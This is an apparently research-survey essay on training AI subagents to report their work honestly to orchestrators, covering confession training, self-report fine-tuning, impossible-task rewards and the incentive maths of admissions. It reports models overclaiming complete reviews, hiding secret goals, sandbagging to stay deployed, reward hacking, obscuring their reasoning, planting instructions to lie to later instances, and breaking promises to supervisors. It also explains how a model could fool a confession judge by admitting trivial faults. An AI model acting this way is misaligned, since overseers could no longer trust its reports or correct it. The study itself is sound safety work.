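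Confidence estimates were more useful when one agent passed its work to another. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to answer the first part of a question and estimate the probability that its answer was right. They trained a second agent to use both to answer the rest. The second agent searched more when the probability was low. The pair answered 59.0% of questions correctly, compared with 47.5% for a similarly trained pair that did not pass on a probability.

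The researchers also hid the probability from the trained second agent without changing anything else, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 50.0%. This is close to the missing experiment on self-reports described earlier, though it tests a single number instead of a full report. The drop may overstate the number's value, because the second agent had learned to expect it.

The quality of the probabilities also mattered. In a version where two agents reported to a third, omitting the part of training that directly corrected the probabilities reduced accuracy to 51.8%, below the 54.8% that a team achieved without probabilities. All the agents were copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the second agent was specially trained to use the probability, so an ordinary orchestrator might gain less.

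Fan and colleagues also used the confidence in the final answers to choose which ones needed another round of searching. Rechecking the least confident 20% raised overall accuracy by 0.74 percentage points, while rechecking a random 20% lowered it by 0.17 points because the new searches replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. The confidence estimates therefore helped much more when the second agent had them while working than when they were used to choose which finished answers to redo.

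## Training models to report honestly

Fan and colleagues could train an agent's confidence because every question in their data had a known answer. Training a subagent to disclose its shortcuts is harder because the grader often reads the same message that the orchestrator would read, so neither can tell when it leaves something out. And a developer who did know that a subagent had skipped a file could penalise the skipping directly instead of rewarding the admission.

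One way around this is to build the failure into the task, so the developer knows in advance what an honest report would contain.

### Rewarding admissions on impossible tasks

OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons in writing before it answers. According to the model's system card, OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as a missing network connection or an unmanageable amount of work. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool or made it return errors, or removed something essential from the request, such as the image a question was about. Earlier models had been especially deceptive in these situations.

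The system card compares the result with o3, an earlier reasoning model:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses when an image was missing | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions it declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, and they showed the largest gains. The fourth uses AbstentionBench, a collection of underspecified and unanswerable questions, and showed a gain of only nine percentage points. The two models differ in many other ways, so this training may not account for the whole difference. In a sample of conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

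A model trained to report some failures honestly can still conceal similar ones. OpenAI's training included broken tools, yet in Guo and colleagues' experiment GPT-5 often concealed that its file reader was broken.

Smyth and colleagues raise a more serious doubt. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after it had begun rewarding admissions, but in OverclaimBench the models' reports were misleading in 205 of the 219 runs (93.6%) where they left files unopened. In 48.4% of those 219 runs, they falsely claimed a complete review. The other nine models combined gave misleading reports in 417 of 555 such runs (75.1%).

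These results don't prove that rewarding admissions had no effect, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without that training to compare with, and OpenAI may have changed its methods since GPT-5. OverclaimBench also uses a different kind of task. Its reviews are long but possible, so an honest agent would have to say that it could have read the remaining files and didn't. A model can learn to recognise an impossible task without learning to admit that it stopped early on a possible one. The evidence therefore suggests that the training was too narrow, at least for tedious work.

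Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough, because the pressure to look finished runs throughout the rest of training. They cite an experiment in which learning to reward hack on coding tasks led a model to misbehave in other ways. Standard safety training removed that misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not when the model worked as an agent. They recommend judging any new training by comparing the model's final reports with its transcripts. Otherwise, a model that simply finishes more of its work will appear to have become more honest.

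Developers may be able to spot some of this pressure before training starts. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a check for whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule that avoids the problem. The experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school math, so it is unknown whether the check works for large models or for open-ended jobs such as file reviews.

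OpenAI's more recent models have also concealed things outside tests designed to provoke concealment. Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that OpenAI disclosed six kinds of incident in September 2026, including models that told future instances of themselves to lie. In 27 cases during training, an unreleased model planted instructions to itself in summaries meant to let a later instance continue a long task. Such a summary works much like a subagent's report, because the next instance relies on it instead of the original work. The phrase quoted in Pearl's headline also shows why an orchestrator should ask for a self-report, since a model that is transparent only if asked would leave a shortcut out of its completion report but disclose it when asked directly.

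### Self-report fine-tuning

OpenAI's approach requires an impossible version of each kind of task. Li and colleagues tested whether a model could learn honesty from much simpler examples and apply it elsewhere. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, uses no reward. The model learns by imitating sample conversations, which the researchers prepared as follows:

1. They had GPT-4.1 write 385 high-school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a correct and an incorrect answer.
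2. They put each question into two conversations, making 770 in total. The assistant answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other.
3. In both conversations, the user then asks whether the previous answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. After a wrong answer, it says something like "No, my previous response was false."
4. They trained GPT-4.1 to produce both of the assistant's messages. It therefore learned to give false answers half the time as well as to admit them.

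The tests were very different from this training. The model had to complete tasks that lasted 20 to 150 turns while pursuing a goal that its instructions told it to hide. In one task, it organised a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it acted as a tutor and tried to get the user's email address. For each of four tasks, the researchers collected 20 runs with a hidden goal and 20 without, and asked each question ten times per run.

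They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Recall is the share of runs with a secret goal in which the model admits to having one, and precision is the share of its admissions that are true. The score is

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal, so it scored 0. After training, it scored 0.98 out of 1. The trained model falsely admitted to a secret goal in at most 1% of the runs where it had none.

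The model also disclosed what the goals were. The researchers divided each goal into three details, and follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. They then gave the model an innocent cover story to use if questioned. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much as before.

After training, the model completed its secret goals about as often as before and was equally good at avoiding suspicion from a monitor. An orchestrator would therefore learn about the behaviour only afterwards, which helps if it can still discard or redo the work.

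A bigger limitation for orchestrated systems is that the model admitted to the goals whether or not it had achieved them. It was disclosing its instructions, but an orchestrator already has those and needs a report of what the subagent did. Disclosing a secret goal also meant disobeying an instruction, which a subagent normally doesn't have to do to admit that it skipped a file. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the model becoming less obedient. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the trained model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%.

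Some models need less training than others. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details under ordinary questioning, while GPT-4.1 revealed none. When the researchers began Claude's answer with words such as "My secret objective is", it revealed everything. But this worked much less well when Claude had a cover story, which it mentioned in almost every interrogation.

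### Which mistakes to train on

Surprisingly, the recipe requires training the model to give false answers as well as to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already filled in, detection fell sharply on two tasks and the follow-up questions recovered no details on any task. This is probably because GPT-4.1 already admitted simple factual errors almost every time, which left the examples with nothing to correct. Training it to give false answers made its later admissions less accurate, so the honest examples then had errors to correct.

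The benefit also depended on the admissions matching what the model believed. The researchers chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong on all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. Training it to correctly call that answer false removed most of the benefit. Training it to incorrectly call the answer true, which matched its apparent belief, restored much of it. This is a reason to build subagents' training examples around failures that are visible in the transcript, such as a file the subagent never opened. Training a subagent to confess to flaws it had no way of noticing may teach it something other than honesty.

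Teaching a model to make mistakes can make it less accurate in general use. In a follow-up from spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. A model trained with the original recipe got 43% of them wrong, and one trained with their own version got 48% wrong. GPT-4.1 got 9% wrong when they asked again. Li and colleagues had found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks, so the damage seems concentrated in questions that resemble the training data. Even so, Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable only for auditing, not for training a model that people will use.

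The researchers tried to fix this by training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 made naturally. The resulting model got only 11% of the factual questions wrong, but it was much less honest in unfamiliar situations. In one test, they told each model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on invented mistakes confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on natural mistakes, the difference was 5 points, the same as for the original GPT-4.1.

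Chaurasia and colleagues have no firm explanation for the poor results on natural mistakes. The model may have believed these mistakes, so that training it to confess to them was like training it to make another false statement. That would fit the earlier result about belief, but the results were almost equally poor for mistakes the model made rarely and mistakes it made most of the time. All their experiments used one model, mostly with a single training run for each version.

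A developer can avoid the side effects by leaving the working model unchanged. Li and colleagues had an ordinary GPT-4.1 perform the tasks, then gave its transcripts to the trained copy and questioned the copy instead. Detection was only slightly worse, but the copy revealed fewer details and no longer reliably withstood the cover stories. In an orchestrated system, a trained copy could answer for an ordinary subagent in the same way, but it would have to read the subagent's whole transcript.

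### Honesty training and a separate honest channel

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several techniques for making dishonest models tell the truth. Training on self-report examples in an ordinary chat format raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test that differed from the training data. Three of these tests used models that the researchers had trained to lie about something specific. These models lied less often after the honesty training, even though its examples were unrelated to their lies. This is encouraging evidence that training models to be honest about one subject can make them more honest about others, although the models were still dishonest in almost half of the cases.

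The researchers also tried to create a marked block of output in which the model would always tell the truth. The idea comes from how many models behave when they write out their reasoning before answering. A model sometimes openly plans to exploit a grader in its reasoning and then hides the plan in its answer, probably because training rewards the answer more directly than the reasoning. If training never rewarded dishonesty inside the marked block, the model might learn to be candid there whatever it did elsewhere.

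Training the model to answer honestly in a designated block didn't clearly work. The researchers trained the model to use a distinctive writing style in the block. To sharpen the contrast, they also tried training it to lie in its ordinary answers to questions it answered honestly in the block. None of these versions did better than a model that had general honesty training and was asked to use the block without being trained to use it. The models told the same lies inside the block as outside it.

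*Split Personality Training* reports a better result for a related idea. The method adds a second, "honest" personality to a model to review the main personality's work. The second personality can see the main one's reasoning but cannot influence it. In a test on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit graders and hide it, the honest personality detected the exploits with 96% accuracy. To find out whether the separate personality matters, the researchers would need to train a model on the same examples written as ordinary questions and answers. If that model did equally well, the benefit would come from the examples, as it apparently did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

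Researchers have also trained agents to call a reporting tool while they are misbehaving (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026, *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*).

### How confession training works

A confession is also a separate channel, but the model learns to use it through rewards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure. The model first completes its main answer. A system message, an instruction from the developer rather than the user, then prompts the model for a confession in the two-part layout described earlier.

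A separate judge scores the confession on whether it lists all the objectives, assesses them accurately and mentions the important uncertainties. This score only trains the model to write confessions and doesn't change the separate reward for the main answer. If subagent 7 hides in its report that it left four files unopened, and a grader gives the report full marks, subagent 7 keeps those marks after confessing and earns more for the confession.

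The judge doesn't need to know whether the answer was correct. OpenAI relies on the hypothesis that an honest confession is usually the easiest way to get a good score. The method is much easier to apply widely than the two approaches above because nobody has to design impossible tasks or insert false answers. Barak and colleagues point out that a developer could add confessions to all of its reinforcement learning, so the model would practise reporting on ordinary work and not only in situations that look like safety tests.

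#### Results before and after training

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as hacking tests, inventing facts and ignoring instructions. These tasks differed from the ones it had trained on. On average, the probability that it misbehaved and then did not confess was 4.4%.

This does not mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's wording suggests that the 4.4% is a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fraction *p* of the runs, its admission rate would be

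*a* = 1 − 0.044/*p*.

The admission rate would be about 91% if the model misbehaved half the time, but only 56% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. An orchestrator would need to know the actual rate to decide how far to trust a subagent that reports no misbehavior.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. Training made the model much more likely to report that it had failed an objective because it misbehaved, and less likely to say it was unsure when it had misbehaved. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, and the model usually said it had complied or didn't raise the subject. The confessions therefore became more informative without producing many more false alarms.

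One apparent exception was a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it was less likely to say that it had missed an objective because it failed deliberately. The researchers read the confessions that left this out and found that most were borderline. In those, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

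This partial confession would still help an orchestrator, because it identifies the results that need redoing. But without knowing why the model failed deliberately, the orchestrator might give the work to another copy of the same model, which could do the same thing for the same reason.

#### Why some confessions fail

Almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues also found that models were more likely to confess when they had misbehaved intentionally than when they had misunderstood the task.

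Confession training should therefore help most when a subagent takes a shortcut, such as judging unopened files by their names, and least when it reads a flaw but misjudges it.

Confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its main answer, so they could remain useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read. When readable reasoning is available, confessions don't fully replace it. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor either the model's reasoning or its confession, and the monitor often did worse with the confession, though in some tests the confession helped. Many of those tests asked whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, which a confession isn't designed to reveal.

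### More honest, or only more thorough?

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic ran the comparison of honesty techniques, doubts that confession training made the model more honest. Marks thinks the model more likely became better at writing confessions.

The lesson from self-report fine-tuning is that honesty training spreads to new situations only if the model would otherwise have been dishonest in the training examples. For example, a model that already says elephants are larger than mice does not become more honest by practising that answer. OpenAI added confessions to its ordinary training tasks, which may tempt a model to cheat in its main answer but don't specifically encourage it to lie about the cheating afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking also confessed fairly well before it had any confession training, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove.

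Marks first suspected that the model had merely learned what the judge scored highly. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that the judge had a different prompt in the final tests and checked only whether the confession described a particular kind of misbehaviour. He added that the tasks were unlike those in training. Marks withdrew the objection, but still thought greater thoroughness was a better explanation than greater honesty.

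Wu gave two more pieces of evidence that fit this view. The OpenAI researchers had examined failed confessions from the model before it was trained and found none that intentionally left something out. Wu also noted that the training judge seemed to score long confessions higher. A longer confession is more likely to mention a given problem, whether or not it exists, and false alarms did rise slightly on some tests.

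In OpenAI's favour, Wu pointed to an experiment in which the ordinary reward encouraged a model to deceive a weak judge about word counts. The model learned to do this, yet its confessions became more accurate. Marks replied that the experiment needed a comparison run without confession training. Marks had seen no evidence that models become less willing to admit to reward hacking as they learn to do it, and weakly expected their confessions to improve even without special training. The OpenAI researchers expected accuracy to stay flat without it. They said they would consider running the comparison, but that it would be technically cumbersome.

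That comparison would show whether confession training caused the improvement, but it would not fully settle the dispute. The trained model might confess more accurately because it had learned to count the words more carefully. Wu argued that trying harder to find the truth is, for most purposes, close to being more honest.

A more decisive experiment would start with a model that knowingly lies when asked about its work. Marks suggested testing confession training on such a model. Researchers could train two copies on tasks unrelated to the lie, one with confessions and one without, and then question both. If the training only makes the model more thorough, the confession-trained copy should report more of the errors it had overlooked but keep telling the lie. If the training makes the model more honest, it should also lie less often. A third copy could answer the same requests phrased as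 ordinary follow-up questions, to show whether the confession format matters.

For many subagents, the distinction hardly matters. A subagent that has lost track of its files needs to be thorough, and extra false alarms are often acceptable. In the earlier example, each additional percentage point of admissions reduces the loss by 0.21 units, and each additional point of false alarms increases it by 0.14. More thorough reporting therefore helps unless it adds more than three points of false alarms for every two points of admissions. The distinction becomes important if training has rewarded a subagent for hiding something, because being thorough gives it no reason to stop hiding it.

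### How closely the tests resemble a subagent's work

It is unclear whether any released model has had confession training. OpenAI called its experiment a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data, and in January 2026 Barak and colleagues still described larger-scale training as something they wanted to try. The OverclaimBench results for GPT-5.6 are therefore weak evidence about confessions. Smyth and colleagues also chose not to question the agents after their final reports, partly to keep the tasks from looking like tests. If asked, the agents might have admitted to many of the gaps, as Greenblatt's agents often did.

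Confessions are the closest in form to what an orchestrator needs, because the instance that did the work writes a structured report afterwards. But in OpenAI's published example, the model reports on a short letter that it can easily reread in full, while a subagent may have to account for hundreds of tool calls. The tasks in self-report fine-tuning are closer to that length, but the model only had to recall a goal from its instructions, not reconstruct what it had done. OpenAI's impossible coding tasks involve the most realistic failures, such as missing access and broken tools, but the model had to disclose the failure in its main answer, without a separate request.

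None of these experiments gave the report to an orchestrator that would act on it. Who reads a report may affect what agents say in it, since Greenblatt's agents made more excuses to AI reviewers than to him. OverclaimBench offers some evidence from whole orchestrated jobs. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, the agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews, depending on the model. But Smyth and colleagues judged only the final report to the user, so we can't tell whether a subagent hid the gap or disclosed it to an orchestrator that then left it out.

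The security review would be a good setting for testing confession training directly. Researchers could assign the same files to subagents with and without it, ask each for the same self-report, and have a program compare the answers with the files each subagent opened. Repeating this many times would give the admission and false alarm rates for both groups. The review should not resemble the tasks used in training, because Chaurasia and colleagues' model passed only the honesty test that resembled its training.

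## Keeping honest reporting worthwhile for the subagent

Further training can undo a subagent's honesty. Suppose a developer keeps training subagent 7 with a grader that reads its report on the ten files. In some attempts, subagent 7 opens only six. The grader gives it 5 out of 10 if it says so and 9 if it claims to have reviewed all ten. Reinforcement learning then favours the false claim, and the admissions gradually disappear. This can happen without any plan to deceive. In this sense, an admission is worthwhile for the subagent when training makes it more likely.

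Opening the other four files would raise the score too, but leaving out one sentence is a much smaller change for the model to learn.

### When the penalty falls on the mention

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case in one of Google's own training runs, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

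Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while the features of solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought the problem was going away. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and reasoning differs from a report to an orchestrator. But a grader that marks down admissions in reports would create the same pressure.

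Such a penalty can also affect text that no grader reads. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that when models were trained in toy environments and penalised for mentioning in their output that they had cheated, they also stopped mentioning it in their chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. A developer who punishes admissions in reports may therefore also lose the evidence a monitor would look for in the transcript.

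Developers can make this mistake without noticing. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in around 8% of episodes, and this was at least its second such incident.

### Rewarding the confession separately

OpenAI's confession training is meant to remove the penalty for honest reporting by letting a model that confesses keep whatever reward its main answer earned. Barak and colleagues compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and collect a second reward. But the judge that scores confessions can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool both that judge and the one that grades its main answer. Barak and colleagues argue that an honest confession is usually the easier way to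 earn the second reward.

They give the example of a hard programming task where the model has a 10% chance of writing a solution that really passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader earns more on average. If the confession judge is just as easy to trick, and accepts a false denial half the time, an honest confession still earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. Getting an honest confession accepted is much easier than solving the programming task, because the model only has to show how it tricked the tests.

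A confession is also easier to grade than the original answer, because the grader can check the one fault the model has pointed out instead of looking for every possible fault. Barak and colleagues expect this to work best for the most blatant and deliberate misbehaviour, where the model can supply the clearest evidence.

They tested the idea in the word-count experiment. A judge that was bad at counting scored both the answers and the confessions, and the model learned to fool it with tricks such as labelling sentences with false word counts. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing when an answer broke the word limits, while the confessions became more accurate and eventually identified nearly 100% of the failures. When the answers met the limits, both the judge and the confessions were usually right, and the confessions were right more often.

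This is good evidence that a grader too weak to assess the work can still be strong enough to train honest reports about it, although the experiment had no comparison run without confession training. The task also suits the argument unusually well, because even a judge that counts badly can check a single sentence once the model has said that the count is wrong. If subagent 7 writes that it never opened `payment_methods.py`, a judge with the transcript can confirm that just as easily. The judge would find it harder to confirm an admission that the subagent reviewed an access check only superficially.

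### Faults that the judge would not find

The argument for confessing assumes that the judge has a fair chance of catching a false denial. A commenter on the OpenAI post objected that this will stop being true as models improve. The worrying cases are those where a model does something wrong that a human probably wouldn't notice, then reports what a human would have concluded from the visible signs. In those cases, checking a report that the work is fine is as hard as checking the work itself.

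OpenAI's side replied that a model would have to predict the judge almost perfectly for this to be the best strategy. If the model sometimes misjudges what it can get away with, confessing is safer, because it can back up a confession with evidence. The judge can also have more computing power than the model, which makes the judge's decisions harder to predict.

The critic answered with an example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of detecting that a model has tampered with a measurement. If the model explains the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the explanation and marking the confession as inaccurate. The judge would then accept a denial 99.9% of the time and an honest confession only 95% of the time, so training would favour the denial. The model could also get full marks by confessing to a few trivial problems and leaving out the serious one.

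This kind of report would be especially misleading to an orchestrator. If subagent 7 admitted that the scanning tool had timed out but didn't admit to leaving four files unopened, the orchestrator might rerun the scanner and trust the rest of the report more because of the admission.

The critic suggested a bonus based on the seriousness of the worst fault the model accurately confesses to. The bonus would have to be large enough to offset the risk that the judge misunderstands. OpenAI's side said it was exploring stronger judges and a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. Another commenter proposed planting subtle opportunities to cheat, so that the developer knows in advance what an honest confession would contain. Training on impossible tasks uses the same approach and has the same weakness, because a model may learn to recognise the planted cases.

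The two sides disagree more about future subagents than present ones. The critic accepted that confessions could help with blatant cheating, and OpenAI's side accepted that models may get better at telling when they are not in training. A judge can easily confirm many of the failures described so far, such as unopened files and broken tools. For subtler faults, the critic's numbers show that separating the rewards is not enough.

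### What an admission costs in an orchestrated system

OpenAI can ignore the confession when it scores the answer, but a self-report is useful only if the orchestrator acts on it. The orchestrator might respond to an admission by rejecting the work or giving the next assignment to a different subagent. If the developer trains subagents on how much of their work is accepted, the admission again lowers the subagent's score.

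Let *h* be the reward for a report that the judge accepts as honest. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, *q*₂ the chance that it accepts a false denial, and *d* the reward that a subagent loses because it made the admission. On average, admitting a failure earns *hq*₁ − *d*, and denying it earns *hq*₂. Admitting therefore pays only if

*h*(*q*₁ − *q*₂) > *d*.

The left-hand side is the highest cost that an honesty reward can offset. The table gives some examples, and the last row uses the critic's numbers:

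| Situation | *h* | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | Admitting pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts half of false denials | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Better judge | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Worse judge | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Worse judge, honesty reward tripled | 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Fault the judge almost never notices | 1 | 0.95 | 0.999 | Never, unless admitting brings a gain |

In OpenAI's training, *d* is zero, so the judge only has to accept true admissions more often than false denials. If subagent 7 earns 1 point when the orchestrator accepts its whole review, but loses credit for the four files it admits to not opening, *d* is 0.4, and honesty and concealment earn the same in the first row. If the orchestrator throws out the entire review, *d* is 1, and the honesty reward would have to exceed 2.5 points to make up for the loss. When the judge almost never notices the fault,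 a larger honesty reward increases the advantage of denying it.

A developer can end up penalizing honest reports without designing a score that does so. They may compare several prompts or models, see that one produces fewer rejected results, and give it more of the work. If that one fails just as often but admits it less, the developer has selected for concealment. Rejecting the work of a subagent already in use does not by itself change the model. It affects honest reporting only if the developer later trains on the outcome or uses it to choose between versions, or if the model has already learned to expect that admissions count against it.

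The cleanest way to reduce *d* is to score the work from evidence other than the subagent's report. If a program counts the files that subagent 7 opened and finds six, the developer can credit subagent 7 with six files whatever its report says. Subagent 7 then loses points for skipping the other files, but no more for admitting it. A developer comparing versions should also use such evidence, since failures that subagents concealed should count for more than failures they disclosed. But this requires checks that find failures without the subagents' help, at least during training, and many subtasks have no such checks.

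### Admissions that cost nothing

If admissions carry no penalty, a subagent could instead attach the same warning to every result, such as "I may have missed something". A judge has little reason to mark this warning as false, and it protects the subagent from blame if someone later finds a fault.

The same kind of calculation shows when false alarms pay. Suppose the work is sound. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the judge accepts an accurate report that all is well, and *r*₂ the chance that it accepts an unnecessary warning. A false alarm earns *hr*₂ − *d* and an accurate report earns *hr*₁. Honest reporting therefore pays on both good and bad work only if

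*h*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) < *d* < *h*(*q*₁ − *q*₂).

If the judge accepts 80% of accurate clean reports but 90% of vague warnings, then without a penalty for warnings, a subagent gains an extra 0.1 on average by giving a vague warning instead of an accurate clean report. With the numbers in the first row of the table, any penalty between 0.1 and 0.4 would discourage vague warnings without discouraging true admissions. A small penalty can therefore be useful, but a developer is unlikely to know these probabilities well enough to set it precisely.

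A better solution is to make false alarms easier to reject. The judge can almost never disprove a vague warning like "I may have missed something", so it could give credit only for warnings that name a specific file, step or requirement, such as "I did not open `exports.py`", which can turn out to be false. When a subagent can't be that specific, the judge could ask for a probability and grade it with the Brier score, so that the subagent would lose credit for blanket doubt.

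Confession training produced few false alarms in OpenAI's tests. But those tests did not include an orchestrator, and subagents may have more incentive to over-report in a system that blames them only for undisclosed faults.

### What economics predicts

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a similar problem among people, known as "cheap talk". A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, the receiver can't verify the sender's messages, and the messages don't directly affect either one's payoff. In their best-known example, the sender knows a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. We can treat *t* as the quality of a subagent's work. The receiver wants to act on the true value, but the sender does best if the receiver acts as if the value were *t* + *b*.

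If both sides understand each other's interests, the sender can't credibly communicate the exact value. It can only indicate which of several ranges the value falls in, and the number of ranges *n* must satisfy

2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* < 1.

When *b* is 0.01, the sender can distinguish up to seven ranges. When *b* is 0.1, it can distinguish only two, below and above 0.3. When *b* is 0.25 or more, the message carries no information.

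For an orchestrator, this suggests that a more detailed confidence scale won't help much if subagents gain from looking better than they are. Removing that gain would help more, and so would asking for evidence, because the orchestrator could then verify a report instead of having to trust it.

Subagents differ from Crawford and Sobel's sender, which knows the truth and chooses whatever message serves it best. A subagent may not know how good its work is, and its reporting habits come from training, so it may stay honest even when lying would benefit it, or exaggerate for no gain. A developer can also change what a subagent gains from its reports, while the receiver in the theory can't change the sender's interests.

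Research on law enforcement addresses how heavily to penalize an admission. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied schemes in which people report their own violations, as companies do under some environmental and safety rules. They found two advantages. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect the people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

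For example, suppose the authority discovers one in five hidden violations and fines those violators 100 each. A violator who stays silent pays 20 on average. If the fine for coming forward is slightly below 20, reporting is cheaper than staying silent, but breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before.

OpenAI's method sets this fine at zero. That encourages confession but leaves the reward for the shortcut in place. A developer could instead charge a little for an admitted shortcut, as long as hiding it costs more on average. If random checks uncover a hidden shortcut with probability *c* and take away *s* points, the condition for admitting becomes

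*h*(*q*₁ − *q*₂) + *cs* > *d*.

With a 20% chance of a check and a penalty of 1 point, the subagent in the first row of the table can lose up to 0.6 points for an admission, rather than 0.4, before honest reporting stops being worthwhile.

Only one of Kaplow and Shavell's two advantages clearly carries over to subagents. An orchestrator saves effort when it needn't search for a failure that a subagent has disclosed. The other advantage is certainty, which people value because they dislike risk. Reinforcement learning mostly responds to average scores, so a certain loss of 20 points has about the same effect as a one-in-five chance of losing 100.

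Legal penalties are also meant to deter choices, but many of the things a subagent should report are not choices. A subagent can't prevent an outside service from failing, and it may have good reason to doubt a result it worked on carefully. Penalizing it for reporting these things would only discourage it from reporting them. If a developer penalizes admissions at all, it should penalize only admissions of shortcuts.

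### Models that side with their grader

The more a real subagent's behaviour follows what it expects a grader to reward, the better these calculations describe it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run, without safety training, and found that this tendency grew during the run.

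A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends whenever the grader and developer agree. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what each side wanted, not how models behaved.

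They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved far more honestly than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honestly when it believed the opposite. In one run, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed. It made the promise, broke it, and didn't tell the supervisor. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report.

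Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in code. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and the leadership, but its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The later versions had therefore probably not just become better at absorbing the documents.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In one of the coding-style tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack, and from 2 to 15 points after Kimi K2.5 did.

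The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so released models with safety training may behave differently. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways. Even so, the results suggest a weakness in honesty rewards. A subagent may confess because it expects a judge to score the confession, and stop confessing when it concludes that only the finished job counts. A high admission rate in training would then be weak evidence of how honestly it reports to an orchestrator.

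The orchestrator can write in each assignment that admissions will not count against the subagent, but the subagent may not believe this. Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences into training documents partly because they expected a capable model to disbelieve them in a prompt, or to treat them as a sign that it was being tested. A developer should compare admission rates with and without such a sentence before relying on it.

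### Training orchestrators and subagents together

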